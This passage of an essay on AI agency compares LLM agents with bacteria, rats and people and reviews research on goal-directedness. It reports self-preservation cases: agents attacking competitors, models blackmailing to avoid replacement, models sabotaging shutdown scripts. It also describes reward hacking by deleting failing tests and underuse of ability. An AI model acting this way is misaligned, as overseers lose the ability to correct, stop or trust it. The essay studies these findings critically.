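This answer doesn't easily account for people who knowingly give up their lives for a goal, as some hunger strikers do. Jaeger treats self-sacrifice as an exception that usually benefits an organism's relatives or others of its species, which doesn't fit a hunger striker very well. Barandiaran and Almendros's view explains the case better. They hold that a person maintains a network of habits, interests and plans as well as a body, and that this network makes up her identity. A hunger striker may be maintaining that identity even as she harms her body. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025)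 likewise traces a path from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. But if habits and commitments can make up a self, it is much harder to rule out in advance that software could have one. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a genuinely digital form of agency may still be possible.

A different reply is that training can give an AI system goals that nobody assigned. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) mention several apparent cases in *OpenLife*. In an earlier simulation by two of them, LLM agents short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned task, and even attacked competitors. In tests that Anthropic reported, models resorted to blackmail to avoid replacement.

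Jaeger anticipates this reply. He says that modern training sets an algorithm's goals indirectly, which fools us into thinking the goals are its own, but that the model is still doing what its makers programmed it to do, which is to complete text. The same argument would count against human goals, since evolution selected only for reproduction and a composer's love of music could equally be called an indirect form of it.

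Defenders of the biological view would do better to concede that nobody assigned these goals but deny that this makes them the system's own. If a bug makes a spelling checker change every surname to "Baker", nobody wanted that result, but it isn't the program's own project. Blackmail to avoid replacement looks more like a project because it seems to protect the system. A defender can reply that models learned from text by mortal people, who write a great deal about survival, and that the behaviour resembles self-preservation even though the system has no self that needs preserving. This is a reasonable suspicion, though it doesn't make the behaviour any less dangerous.

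The remaining reply is that the source of a goal has no bearing on whether a system now acts on it. Suppose a laboratory built an exact copy of a bacterium, molecule by molecule. Both would swim towards sugar, and it would be absurd to say that only one of them was an agent, even though only the original has billions of years of ancestry. If ancestry makes no difference here, it is hard to see why it should matter that an LLM agent's goal came from a user.

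This is a strong objection to Jaeger's formula, which is about where goals come from. It doesn't apply to the 2009 definition, which is only about how a system is organised now. The copied bacterium has no history, but its survival is at stake because it will die if it doesn't feed. On this view, an LLM agent has nothing at stake, even though its training and whatever its runtime has stored give it a long history.

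The objector can still ask why a system needs to have something at stake in order to act. The warehouse robot that avoids the fallen shelf might make the same turn if its survival depended on the parcel. The best argument on the biological side is that if the robot drops the parcel, the warehouse has lost something, but nothing about the robot seems to make this a failure for the robot too. Someone who thinks that agency requires beliefs and desires will answer that the robot failed to bring about what it valued. That answer depends on whether the robot can value anything when nothing can go well or badly for it, and neither side has an argument that should convince the other.

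### Agents that have to earn their keep

If AI systems are not agents because they have nothing at stake, engineers could try to give them a stake. Masumori and colleagues, who work on artificial life, set up six LLM agents, each organised around staying in operation instead of an assigned task. The agents ran on Claude, Gemini, GPT and a local Gemma model, and had memory, tools and accounts on the open internet. Each model call used money from the agent's budget, and an agent counted as dead when its budget ran out. The published results cover about twelve weeks, ending in mid-June 2026.

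The runtime woke each agent at intervals with a prompt that included files the agent had written about itself and how it should act. The agent could revise these files, which would shape its next session. This part of the design comes closest to organisational closure. Early on, the runtime woke one agent every five minutes, and the agent used most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its main file as a message to "the next self who wakes up".

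None of the agents earned enough to support itself. They began with a fixed balance of $600, and when it became clear this would run out, Masumori and colleagues introduced an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of essays that sami had compiled and put on sale. This was the first money any of the agents had made outside tasks from the researchers.

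The agents did become more active on their own. The researchers counted a chat message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous fifteen minutes, and the share of such messages rose from very little to a clear majority. The steep rise came after they changed the prompt in late April. They deleted the underlying software's text describing each agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals and forbidding it to pursue self-preservation. They told the agents instead that they were artificial life, living in the real world. Masumori and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the new wording from anything that emerged by itself.

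This matters for the biological view because the agents were already spending from a limited budget before the prompt changed, and the risk of running out had not produced much activity. A bacterium maintains itself without being told that it is alive. An experiment could test the two influences separately by giving some agents a budget that can really run out, without mentioning survival, and telling others, whose funding is secure, that they will die. If only the second group started to economise and look for income, the cause would be what the agents were told rather than a real risk of running out.

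The agents also grew easier to tell apart. The researchers measured how tightly each agent's writing clustered by content. In the agents' unprompted writing, the separation rose from near zero to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level. In conversation, it stayed near zero. Masumori and colleagues describe this as individuation, but it isn't individuality in the 2009 sense, because an agent can write distinctively without producing itself.

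"Death" in this experiment is only a rule, and an agent whose files are intact can start again as soon as somebody tops up its account. Neither point is decisive, since a company also goes under because of rules about money, and some bacteria can survive freezing and revive. The more serious problem is that the agents' work brought in almost no money to pay for the computing they needed to keep working. They kept going because the researchers paid for them, created their accounts and repaired their faults, which puts them closer to the kitten than to the bacterium.

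Masumori and colleagues cite the 2009 conditions as their standard for agency, describe present coding agents as sophisticated automation, and claim neither closure nor self-production for their own system. They do claim that researchers can now build such agents and study them in the open world. They were also struck that a model that competently solves the problems it is given is much weaker at finding problems whose solution would keep it running. This is roughly what the biological view would predict, although the websites the agents dealt with partly explain the result. Many require a phone number or a test designed to keep out bots, so even an agent with a good plan for supporting itself might have been unable to sign up.

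## How animals and humans act, and where present AI systems differ

A rat looks for food without being prompted, but this doesn't show what part the food plays in its behaviour. A rat that presses a lever for pellets may press because it expects and wants a pellet, or it may have pressed so often that the sight of the lever is enough to trigger the action. The two rats will behave alike until something changes, just as a robot that seeks the exit behaves like one replaying a recorded route until somebody moves the exit. Psychologists tell the rats apart in two standard ways, by spoiling the food or by breaking the link between pressing the lever and getting food.

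### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then put one group of rats off the food it had earned and a control group off the free food. The usual way to do this is to let a rat eat the food, then inject the rat with lithium chloride to make it ill. When they let the rats press the lever again without delivering any food, the rats put off the earned food pressed less than the control rats.

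Both groups had acquired an aversion, and Adams and Dickinson checked that the two aversions were of similar strength, so a general effect of the treatment can't explain the difference. Withholding the food in the final test was just as important, because if pellets had still arrived, a rat could have tasted one, found it disgusting and learned then to stop pressing. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings this food and that this food is disgusting.

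Psychologists use a procedure called outcome devaluation to separate goal-directed behaviour, which drops when the outcome loses its value, from habit, which continues. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) notes that a rat with a habit will keep pressing a lever for pellets it would refuse if offered them.

The procedure also works without poison. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters let mice fill up for 45 minutes on the flavour of liquid food they had earned by pressing a lever. On another day, the same mice filled up on a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour the lever used to produce.

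### Making the lever irrelevant

The other test, contingency degradation, leaves the food as attractive as ever but makes pressing pointless. Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, worked out how to do this with 57 rats that pressed a lever for water. Hammond set one chance of water for each second in which a rat pressed and another for each second in which it didn't. The difference between them measures how much pressing helps:

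ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

In a later version, reported in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, the first press in any second had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a food pellet. The experimenters then added the same chance of a pellet in each second without a press, which reduced ΔP from 0.05 to zero. In a twenty-minute session, a rat could then expect about 60 pellets whether it pressed every second or never pressed.

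Each press was still as likely to produce food as before. If food strengthened whatever the rat had just done, the rat would have no obvious reason to slow down, but a rat that keeps track of how much extra food pressing brings should press less. The rats worked for two flavours of pellet, only one of which was also given free, so the experimenters could compare the two to separate the effect of breaking the link between pressing and food from the effect of having more food around.

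### What practice does

Experimenters have repeatedly found that rats give up a recently learned response when its outcome loses its value, but keep making one they have practised for a long time. The amount of practice this takes varies widely. According to Bouton, a habit can form after about 360 pairings of a press with a pellet when rats can press throughout a long session. But when his laboratory made pellets available only during a 30-second tone, rats still pressed less once the pellets had lost their value, even after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 pairings.

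Bouton's group noticed that only about half of these tones had brought any food. They compared rats that could earn a pellet in every tone with rats that could earn one in half of them, keeping the total number of pairings equal. Only the rats with the predictable reward formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once they know how it will turn out. Dickinson had earlier proposed that habits form when an animal no longer experiences a connection between how fast it presses and how often it gets food. With long training, the animal settles into a steady rate and stops seeing what would happen if it pressed more or less. On both accounts, habits depend on the kind of training as well as its length.

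Even the order in which goal-directed action and habit appear isn't fixed. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats ignored the reward's loss of value after two and eight training sessions, responded to it after 16, and ignored it again after 31. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many studies in which extensive training produced no habit. Bouton adds that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can undo a habit by making the animal sensitive to the outcome again.

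It has been surprisingly hard to produce the effect in people. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues reported five failed attempts in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025), Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues tried breaking the link between action and reward instead of devaluing the reward. In their first experiment, 50 students pressed keys to earn points when shapes appeared on a screen. During training, a press had a 60% chance of earning points in any given second, and doing nothing never earned any. The students practised with one shape for 24 two-minute blocks and with another for six. Then the rule changed without warning, so that pressing still earned points 60% of the time but doing nothing earned them 90% of the time.

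If the extra practice had created a habit, the students should have found it harder to stop pressing for the first shape. But their pressing fell by about the same amount for both shapes, on average from 0.90 to 0.38 presses per second for the first and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. Two further experiments also found no effect of extra practice.

People form habits in everyday life, as when someone types an old password a week after changing it. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* suggests that laboratory training may be too short to produce such habits, and that weeks or months of repetition may be necessary. *The evaluation of devaluation* raises the separate problem that some apparent habits in human experiments may have come from a failure to make the reward unattractive.

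These tests classify a behaviour at a particular stage of training, not a whole species. The same rat can press the same lever as a goal-directed action one week and out of habit a few weeks later. We should expect similar variation in an LLM agent, which might call one tool for its result and another because similar prompts usually led to that call in training.

### Why telling a model is not the same test

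Researchers can run an outcome devaluation test on a machine. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes a simulated learner that earned a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then going to the food tray. In a separate phase, the researchers changed the food's value to −1 by pairing it with poison, then tested whether the learner still pressed the lever. The learner was a small reinforcement-learning model built to explain animal behaviour. We can't predict from it, or from the experiments on rats, mice and students, how a language model would do on such a test.

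A simple test would be to let an LLM agent book aisle seats for a while, then add a line to the prompt saying that aisle seats are no longer any good, and see whether it stops booking them. It probably would. This would be useful to know about the agent, but it would not show what the rat's behaviour shows, for three reasons.

Adams and Dickinson's rats learned about the lever in one place and the bad food in another, and had to connect the two themselves. The prompt presents the seats and their new value together, so the model doesn't have to make that connection. A language model has also learned from a great deal of text in which someone hears that the fish has gone bad and orders something else, so it could produce the right response without ever having valued the outcome.

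Unlike a rat's illness, the line in the prompt may also work as an instruction. "Aisle seats are no longer any good" is a polite way of saying "stop booking aisle seats", and developers train models to follow instructions.

Finally, the rat's own desire for the food changes, whereas the line in the prompt tells the model what somebody else wants. That line can alter the model's behaviour without altering anything that training gave it. Even in rats, there is some evidence that associating a food with illness isn't always enough to make them work less for it. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe earlier experiments in which thirsty rats became ill once after drinking sugar water. The rats later pressed less for it only if they had first tasted it again and found it unpleasant. Robert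 Rescorla, however, found that rats responded less even without this second taste.

Balleine and colleagues tried to reconcile these results by training rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get the sugar water. After the illness, the rats performed the second action, the one closest to the reward, less often whether or not they had tasted the sugar water again. They performed the first action less often only if they had tasted it again. The rats seemed to need direct experience of the changed reward before they reduced actions further from it. It isn't obvious what the equivalent of that experience would be for a model reading a sentence.

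One could object that experimenters sometimes devalue rewards for people simply by telling them, as Molinero and colleagues mention. But those people have already learned the response by making it many times for a reward that they want. The instruction changes the value of something that was already guiding them, or wasn't. To give a language model a comparable test, we would have to train it first:

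1. Give the model two tools with meaningless names. One produces reports in format A and the other in format B. Reward the model equally for getting either, until it uses both tools often.
2. Take the tools away. Hand the model reports in both formats, and train it to reject those in format A.
3. Return the tools, withhold the reports, and count how often the model calls each tool.

A second copy of the model would learn to reject format B. If each copy then avoided the tool whose reports it had learned to reject, we would have the same kind of evidence that Adams and Dickinson had about their rats. We could repeat the test after ten times as much training to see whether the calls had become habitual. We would degrade the contingency by letting reports arrive just as often when the model didn't call the tool. The experiment would be better than the original in one respect, because both groups,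 unlike groups of rats, could start as exact copies of the same model.

### Lizards, squirrels, apes and people

The two tests distinguish kinds of behaviour within one animal. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello is more interested in how the organisation of behaviour changed in the lineage that led to humans. He describes four kinds of agency, each adding a level of control to the one before, and uses living animals as stand-ins for our ancestors.

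Tomasello uses lizards as his model for goal-directed agency, which appeared in early vertebrates. A lizard hunting insects looks for prey, decides whether to go after it, and adjusts if the prey moves. Intentional agency appeared in early mammals, and his model for it is squirrels. A squirrel can consider more than one course of action before it moves and can hold back an impulse, as when it pauses on a branch before choosing where to jump. Great apes, such as chimpanzees, have rational agency. They can also monitor their own decisions and partly understand why things happen and what others are trying to do.

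The last kind, socially normative agency, is found only in humans. Tomasello thinks it began with pairs of people who foraged together, formed a joint goal and expected each other to do their share. Later, cultures developed norms that applied to everyone in the group. A chimpanzee may be angry at a companion who takes its food, but a person can also protest when someone jumps a queue she isn't standing in.

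Tomasello sets a higher threshold for agency than defenders of the biological view do, since they count bacteria as agents. He excludes even small worms whose movements are largely direct responses to stimuli.

The scheme's weakness is that it ranks abilities in a single order when they needn't go together. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) compare living things by the size of the largest goals they can pursue in space and time. A bacterium keeps track of the sugar around it, whereas a person may try to ensure that food prices stay stable after she dies. But Pezzulo and Levin stress that an organism can do well on one dimension and badly on another. A honey bee, for example, can navigate over a large area but may have a limited grasp of time. It's therefore hard to say whether a bee ranks above or below a lizard. A living lizard is also an uncertain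 guide to an animal that died hundreds of millions of years ago.

Tomasello was describing the evolutionary line that led to humans, which doesn't include bees, so we have no reason to expect agents with a different history to acquire the same abilities in the same order. LLM agents clearly haven't, since they can draft a code of conduct for a sports club, which draws on the norms of Tomasello's last stage, but have nothing that corresponds to a lizard's hunger.

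### Prediction inside control, and control around prediction

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* attributes this odd profile to how LLM agents came about. In animals, control of the body came first. Newer parts of the brain mostly adjusted and coordinated what the older parts were already doing, rather than replacing them. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep an animal breathing and upright. Loops through the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help choose between competing actions. The cerebellum corrects movements by predicting how they will turn out, and the cortex adds richer predictions that bias these systems without taking them over. On this account, brains make predictions because this helps them control behaviour.

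Developers built LLM agents in the opposite order, first training a network to predict text for its own sake and then adding a runtime that turns the text into actions. The paper calls the boundary between the network and the runtime the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' division of mind from body, but uses the term to describe software, not to make a claim about minds.

When a waiter carrying a tray of glasses slips, reflexes start to steady him before he has had time to think, and what he sees and feels changes his next step. If a website stops responding to a ticket-buying agent, a rule in the runtime may determine whether to try again, and information about the delay reaches the model only if the runtime includes it as text in the prompt. Similarly, the runtime can act on the model's uncertainty only if it appears in the model's text or in the inputs to a tool.

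This arrangement works as well as it does because human text already contains the results of human control. A model trained on repair manuals and programmers' discussions starts out with solutions that people found by trial and error. But it can know how people describe a task without knowing how often its own attempts will succeed. The paper argues that LLM agents can therefore talk fluently about a plan but judge poorly whether they can carry it out.

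Present AI systems can also be sensitive to changes that seem trivial, such as a different format for describing the same tools. By contrast, Pezzulo and Levin describe an experiment in which researchers moved tadpoles' eyes to their tails, where the optic nerves connected to the spinal cord instead of the brain. The tadpoles could still learn a visual task using these eyes, although nothing in their evolution had prepared them for this arrangement.

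Two differences between systems are easy to confuse: whether a system learned mainly by predicting text or from the consequences of its actions, and whether its memory, stopping rules and so on lie inside or outside the part that learned. An LLM trained entirely through trial and error would still have a Cartesian cut if an external runtime managed its memory. Some AI systems also don't start from human text. As Chai and Railton point out, AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and its developers found that it played better with less human input. The contrast with brains therefore applies to LLM agents, not to AI in general.

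*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* expressly denies that an artificial agent has to be built like a brain, since much of the brain's organisation may reflect the accidents of evolution and the need to save energy. Comparing animals with LLM agents does let us ask, for each difference, whether a change in training or software could remove it.

### Six differences, and which of them are closing

| | Animals and people | LLM agents in 2026 | Kind of difference |
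|---|---|---|---|
| What starts activity | Needs, surroundings and, in people, plans | The runtime calls the model after a request, an event or a timer | Present design, already narrowing |
| Bodily needs | They change what is worth doing from one hour to the next | None, unless engineers add something to regulate | Present design, though on the biological view one of principle |
| Learning from actions after training | It continues throughout life | Mostly through text in the prompt | Present design, already narrowing |
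| Memory and persistence | One continuing body carries its own history | The runtime stores records and feeds them back | Present design, already narrowing |
| One body or many copies | One body | Any number of copies at once | Principle, for software on ordinary computers |
| Shared norms | People hold one another to them | Models learn them from text, and operators enforce them | Present design in part, and possibly widening |

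An LLM does nothing until the runtime calls it, but the runtime can do so without a person prompting it. For example, a timer woke the artificial-life agents that Masumori and colleagues described in 2026. Animals act on internal states such as hunger, but people also respond to timers, as when an alarm gets them out of bed. AI agents differ more from animals and people in how their goals are set. Chai and Railton observe that animals and people change their final goals as well as their plans, and suggest that this helps them cope when circumstances change. The goals of AI agents still come mostly from their users.

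Needs start behaviour, and satisfying them reduces it. For the mice that had drunk their fill, drinking itself lowered the value of having more, without their having to read that they were full. In animals, signals about the state of the body are continuously available to the circuits that choose actions. By contrast, fixing fifty bugs doesn't make a coding agent any less inclined to fix another. Engineers could give a robot something similar to an animal's needs by making the value of reaching its charger rise as its battery ran down, so as far as controlling behaviour goes, this is a difference of design. Someone who thinks that only self-maintaining beings have anything at stake will say that the robot still doesn't need the charge.

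How AI systems learn is changing faster. A rat can learn something from every press of a lever, whereas an ordinary LLM stops changing when its training ends. It can respond to a failed tool call while the result is in its prompt, but it will make the same mistake next week unless the runtime has kept a record. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Large Language Models* that learning during use has a growing role, and that the runtime may adapt an agent's behaviour to feedback on its actions. Developers also increasingly train models on the results of long sequences of tool calls. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, the model can then learn when to stop or how to recover from an error, which the runtime used to handle. This makes LLM agents more like animals in how they acquire skills, but the training happens before anyone uses them, so it doesn't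 make them learn during use.

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) explains most clearly why memory matters to agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that what an agent does next always depends partly on what it has learned and achieved as an individual. For example, the owner of a cat that often pushes things off tables stops leaving mugs there because she knows what to expect of that particular cat. They concluded that the LLMs of the time were not yet agents, but thought that an agent could perhaps be built by combining an existing agent architecture with modules for carrying out tasks.

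Memory has since become a standard part of agent design. Van Duijn and colleagues cover three ways of providing it: further training, longer or compressed prompts, and a separate store that the agent manages. An LLM agent with a separate store relies on it for most of its memory, whereas a person uses a notebook only as a supplement, and someone else can edit the agent's store. The store still gives the agent a kind of individual history. The agent might even meet van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's standard better than a single-celled organism, whose reactions, they say, seem to depend on its species rather than its experience.

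Software can be copied, unlike an animal, and this difference looks the least likely to disappear. When one rat learns to avoid a food, the rat in the next cage does not learn to avoid it. A company can run the same model in thousands of conversations at once, or copy an agent's files halfway through a job and let the two copies finish it differently. The company could run only one copy, or tie it to a single robot, but that would be a choice about how to use the software. If someone says that "the agent" remembers a customer, they could therefore mean the model, one running copy of it, or a set of files that several copies share.

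LLMs often conform to norms, because the text they learned from is full of human conventions and procedures. But taking part in norms, in Tomasello's sense, would mean holding others to them and accepting correction under them. Chai and Railton include joint planning and regulating oneself by norms among the marks of more sophisticated agency. At present, an operator who dislikes what an agent does usually changes its permissions or instructions, which is not how we treat a colleague. Better memory might allow an agent to accept a correction and stick to it, so part of this difference comes from how agents are designed.

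The training that makes LLM agents more like animals in other ways could make them less like people in following human conventions. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that when developers reward a model for results, imitation of human procedure influences it less, and it may learn to exploit gaps in the reward or in the runtime's checks. A model trained on programmers' writing will have learned the convention that one doesn't fix a failing test by deleting it. But if its reward depends only on how many tests fail, it can earn the same reward by deleting the test as by fixing the code.

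## Whether present AI systems pursue goals, and which part of them does

If a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code, it may have been pursuing its reward, or it may just have been bad at fixing code. Similarly, if a ticket-buying agent buys the wrong seats, it may have been unable to find the right ones, it may have been able to but didn't check, or it may have lost track of what the user wanted. Researchers have studied these possibilities separately, by testing how long a task a system can complete, whether it uses its full ability on an assigned goal, and whether it keeps the same goals across situations. A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

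### Completing long tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Since 2024 the horizon had been doubling about every 89 days.

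These figures are approximate. In March 2026 METR corrected its values for recent models, lowering them by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that. A 16-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person 16 hours, not that the model works alone for that long.

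The ability of LLM agents to complete long software tasks is good evidence that they pursue goals in the minimal sense that Dung describes. Something usually goes wrong during a software task that takes a person a whole day, and a system that completes the task has to notice the problem and find another way. Length alone isn't enough, because a script can copy a million files without adjusting to anything. The length of the tasks a model completes also doesn't show how hard it tried on the tasks it failed.

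### Doing less than it could

A student who fails an exam may lack the ability or may not have made the effort. To separate the two in language models, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared how well a model did on a task with how well it could have done if it had used all of its ability. Their measure is

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*c − *R*₀),

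where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*c is the result they would expect from full use of the model's ability. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choice gives 15 cm on average, full use of its ability would give 18 cm, and it actually averages 17.1 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.7. A weak model can still score 1 if it does its best.

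*R*c is hard to find. Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high, in which a model could measure a block any number of times but got a slightly different result each time. They first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. Then they simulated thousands of towers built by a planner that made errors of the same size and always chose the blocks it estimated to be tallest. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two equal towers and building them despite random interference.

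In March and April 2025, researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, added "However, for now, I'll proceed", and built a poor tower.

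The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score measures something stable about each of them. It also measures more than ability. GPT-4o could follow building instructions almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the towers. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained far below what its ability would allow.

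The measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also train models to be brief and finish promptly, so a model that takes too few measurements may be serving that other goal. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, because these kept making up the environment's replies. We can therefore learn little from the scores about the agents of late 2026, most of which rely on reasoning.

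In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a newer reasoning model, OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20B, navigate mazes drawn in text. The model did about as well after they rotated a maze, reflected it, or swapped its start and exit as it had before. A robot replaying a recorded route would have failed because the exit had moved. The model also solved every maze in which it had to fetch a key to open a door.

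The model did slightly worse when Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key. It picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. This looks like the machine equivalent of a habit, since a key is worth having in most games and stories. The researchers also trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal states. They found a rough map of the maze, with approximate positions for the model and the exit, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Researchers can therefore judge a move by the model's own map as well as by where the exit really was. From behaviour alone, they couldn't have told whether the model made bad moves because its map had the exit in the wrong place.

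### Failing the same way twice

Someone who takes the wrong train every morning may be trying to get somewhere else, but someone who takes a different wrong train each day is probably just confused. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this idea to the errors of language models. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

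error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. Incoherence here means the variance divided by the total error. A model that always makes the same mistake scores 0, and one whose mistakes follow no pattern scores 1.

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent they were, meaning that a larger share of their error came from variance. This also held among attempts at the same question, although longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions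 was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

RobertM argued on the forum LessWrong, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that this definition of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. The definition counts a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 as extremely incoherent, because nearly all of its error is variance, even though the model is rarely wrong. It also counts a rock as perfectly coherent. A reply on behalf of the researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing term and that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for advanced AI. They now call the measure "error-incoherence".

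The objection is right about the name and about forecasts of superhuman AI. It also explains how error-incoherence and METR's time horizons can rise together, since a model may make far fewer mistakes overall while a larger share of the rest are random.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* raises a different doubt, about comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. A long argument can make more of the possible answers seem plausible than a short one. If so, the question itself would make answers vary more after long reasoning, regardless of who was reasoning. Hägele and colleagues' data can't rule this out.

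In October 2026 Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested newer models and reached a more favourable result. They argue that a perfectly coherent model may still vary its answers because the question is ambiguous or because it has no preference. So they wrote 175 short questions that have one clear reading and are either high-stakes or have an obviously desirable answer. They put each question to a model 20 times, and another model sorted the replies into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. The spread is

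*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of replies in each position. If 18 replies out of 20 take one position and two take another, *H* is about 0.33, which is equivalent to 1.4 equally common positions.

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Anthropic's recent Fable, averaged 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. All 20 replies agreed on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. Graham and colleagues also reanalysed Hägele and colleagues' raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency improved with model size.

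These results don't refute the finding about long reasoning, because Graham and colleagues asked short questions and gave the models no tools. They also designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, and say it doesn't prove that the leading models are coherent. The test does show that current models rarely contradict themselves outright on clear, important questions.

### Preferences that don't carry over

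Giving the same answer to the same question is a fairly low standard for having a goal. We would expect someone who prefers trains to planes to go on preferring them when the destination changes. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), looked for preferences of this more general kind by giving models thousands of choices between two outcomes. They then tried to assign each outcome a value that would account for the choices. In the statistical model they used, due to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, the probability of choosing A over B is

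P(A over B) = Φ( (μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²) ),

where μ is an outcome's average value to the chooser, σ is how much that value fluctuates, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If a model's choices go in circles, no set of values will fit them well. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved steadily as models grew more capable, and concluded that AI systems were developing value systems of their own.

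Graham and colleagues describe later research that weakens this conclusion. Some of the original questions required the model to choose between saving people from one country and saving people from another. A model with no preference still has to name a country, and a faint association with one of the names may sway it. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option in 2025, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

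In 2026 Ajayi and colleagues made controlled edits to the options. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer a version of A with more of whatever made it attractive, but models at every level of capability often didn't. The same year, Trhlik and colleagues found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task it is doing, and Zhou and Ackerman found that its stated preferences don't predict what it does on real tasks. A good fit therefore shows that a model's answers to one kind of question are orderly, but researchers would have to find the same order in its behavior to show that it has values.

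The evidence on goals that come from a prompt is more encouraging. In a *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift, Arike and colleagues studied agents that gradually stop following their instructions. Drift was worst when the agents had first worked towards an instrumental goal, one that mattered only as a means to something else. The distance back to the instructions in the prompt couldn't alone explain this, because the agents drifted less when the researchers filled the same stretch with a single repeated word. The researchers concluded that the agents were mostly continuing the pattern of what had come before. *Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026) reported that recent models running a simulated hedge fund were much better at sticking to the goal of maximising profit, even under pressure to abandon it.

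### Models that resist being shut down

Experiments first reported in 2025 seemed to show models pursuing a goal that nobody had given them. Schlatter and colleagues had reasoning models work through a series of problems and told them to allow a shutdown. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working.

This could be self-preservation, or it could be pursuit of the assigned task, since a model can't solve the remaining problems once it is off. The instructions may also have been unclear, so that the models had to guess whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown mattered more, where a person might have asked.

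A model that wanted to survive should resist shutdown even when it has no work left or has been told plainly that shutdown comes first, whereas a model that was only trying to finish its task, or was unsure what its user wanted, should comply once told that shutdown comes first. Graham and colleagues report that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested this in 2025. Most of the resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown took priority over the problems.

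This is strong evidence against a robust drive to survive, because one sentence about priorities should not remove such a drive. It doesn't show whether the model was pursuing the task or was confused about the instructions, because the added sentence both clarifies the task and changes it. Schlatter and colleagues also reported that resistance depended partly on how strongly the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake. Confusion about priorities doesn't obviously explain this. The model might want to survive, or, as defenders of the biological view would say, it might only be imitating what people write about survival.

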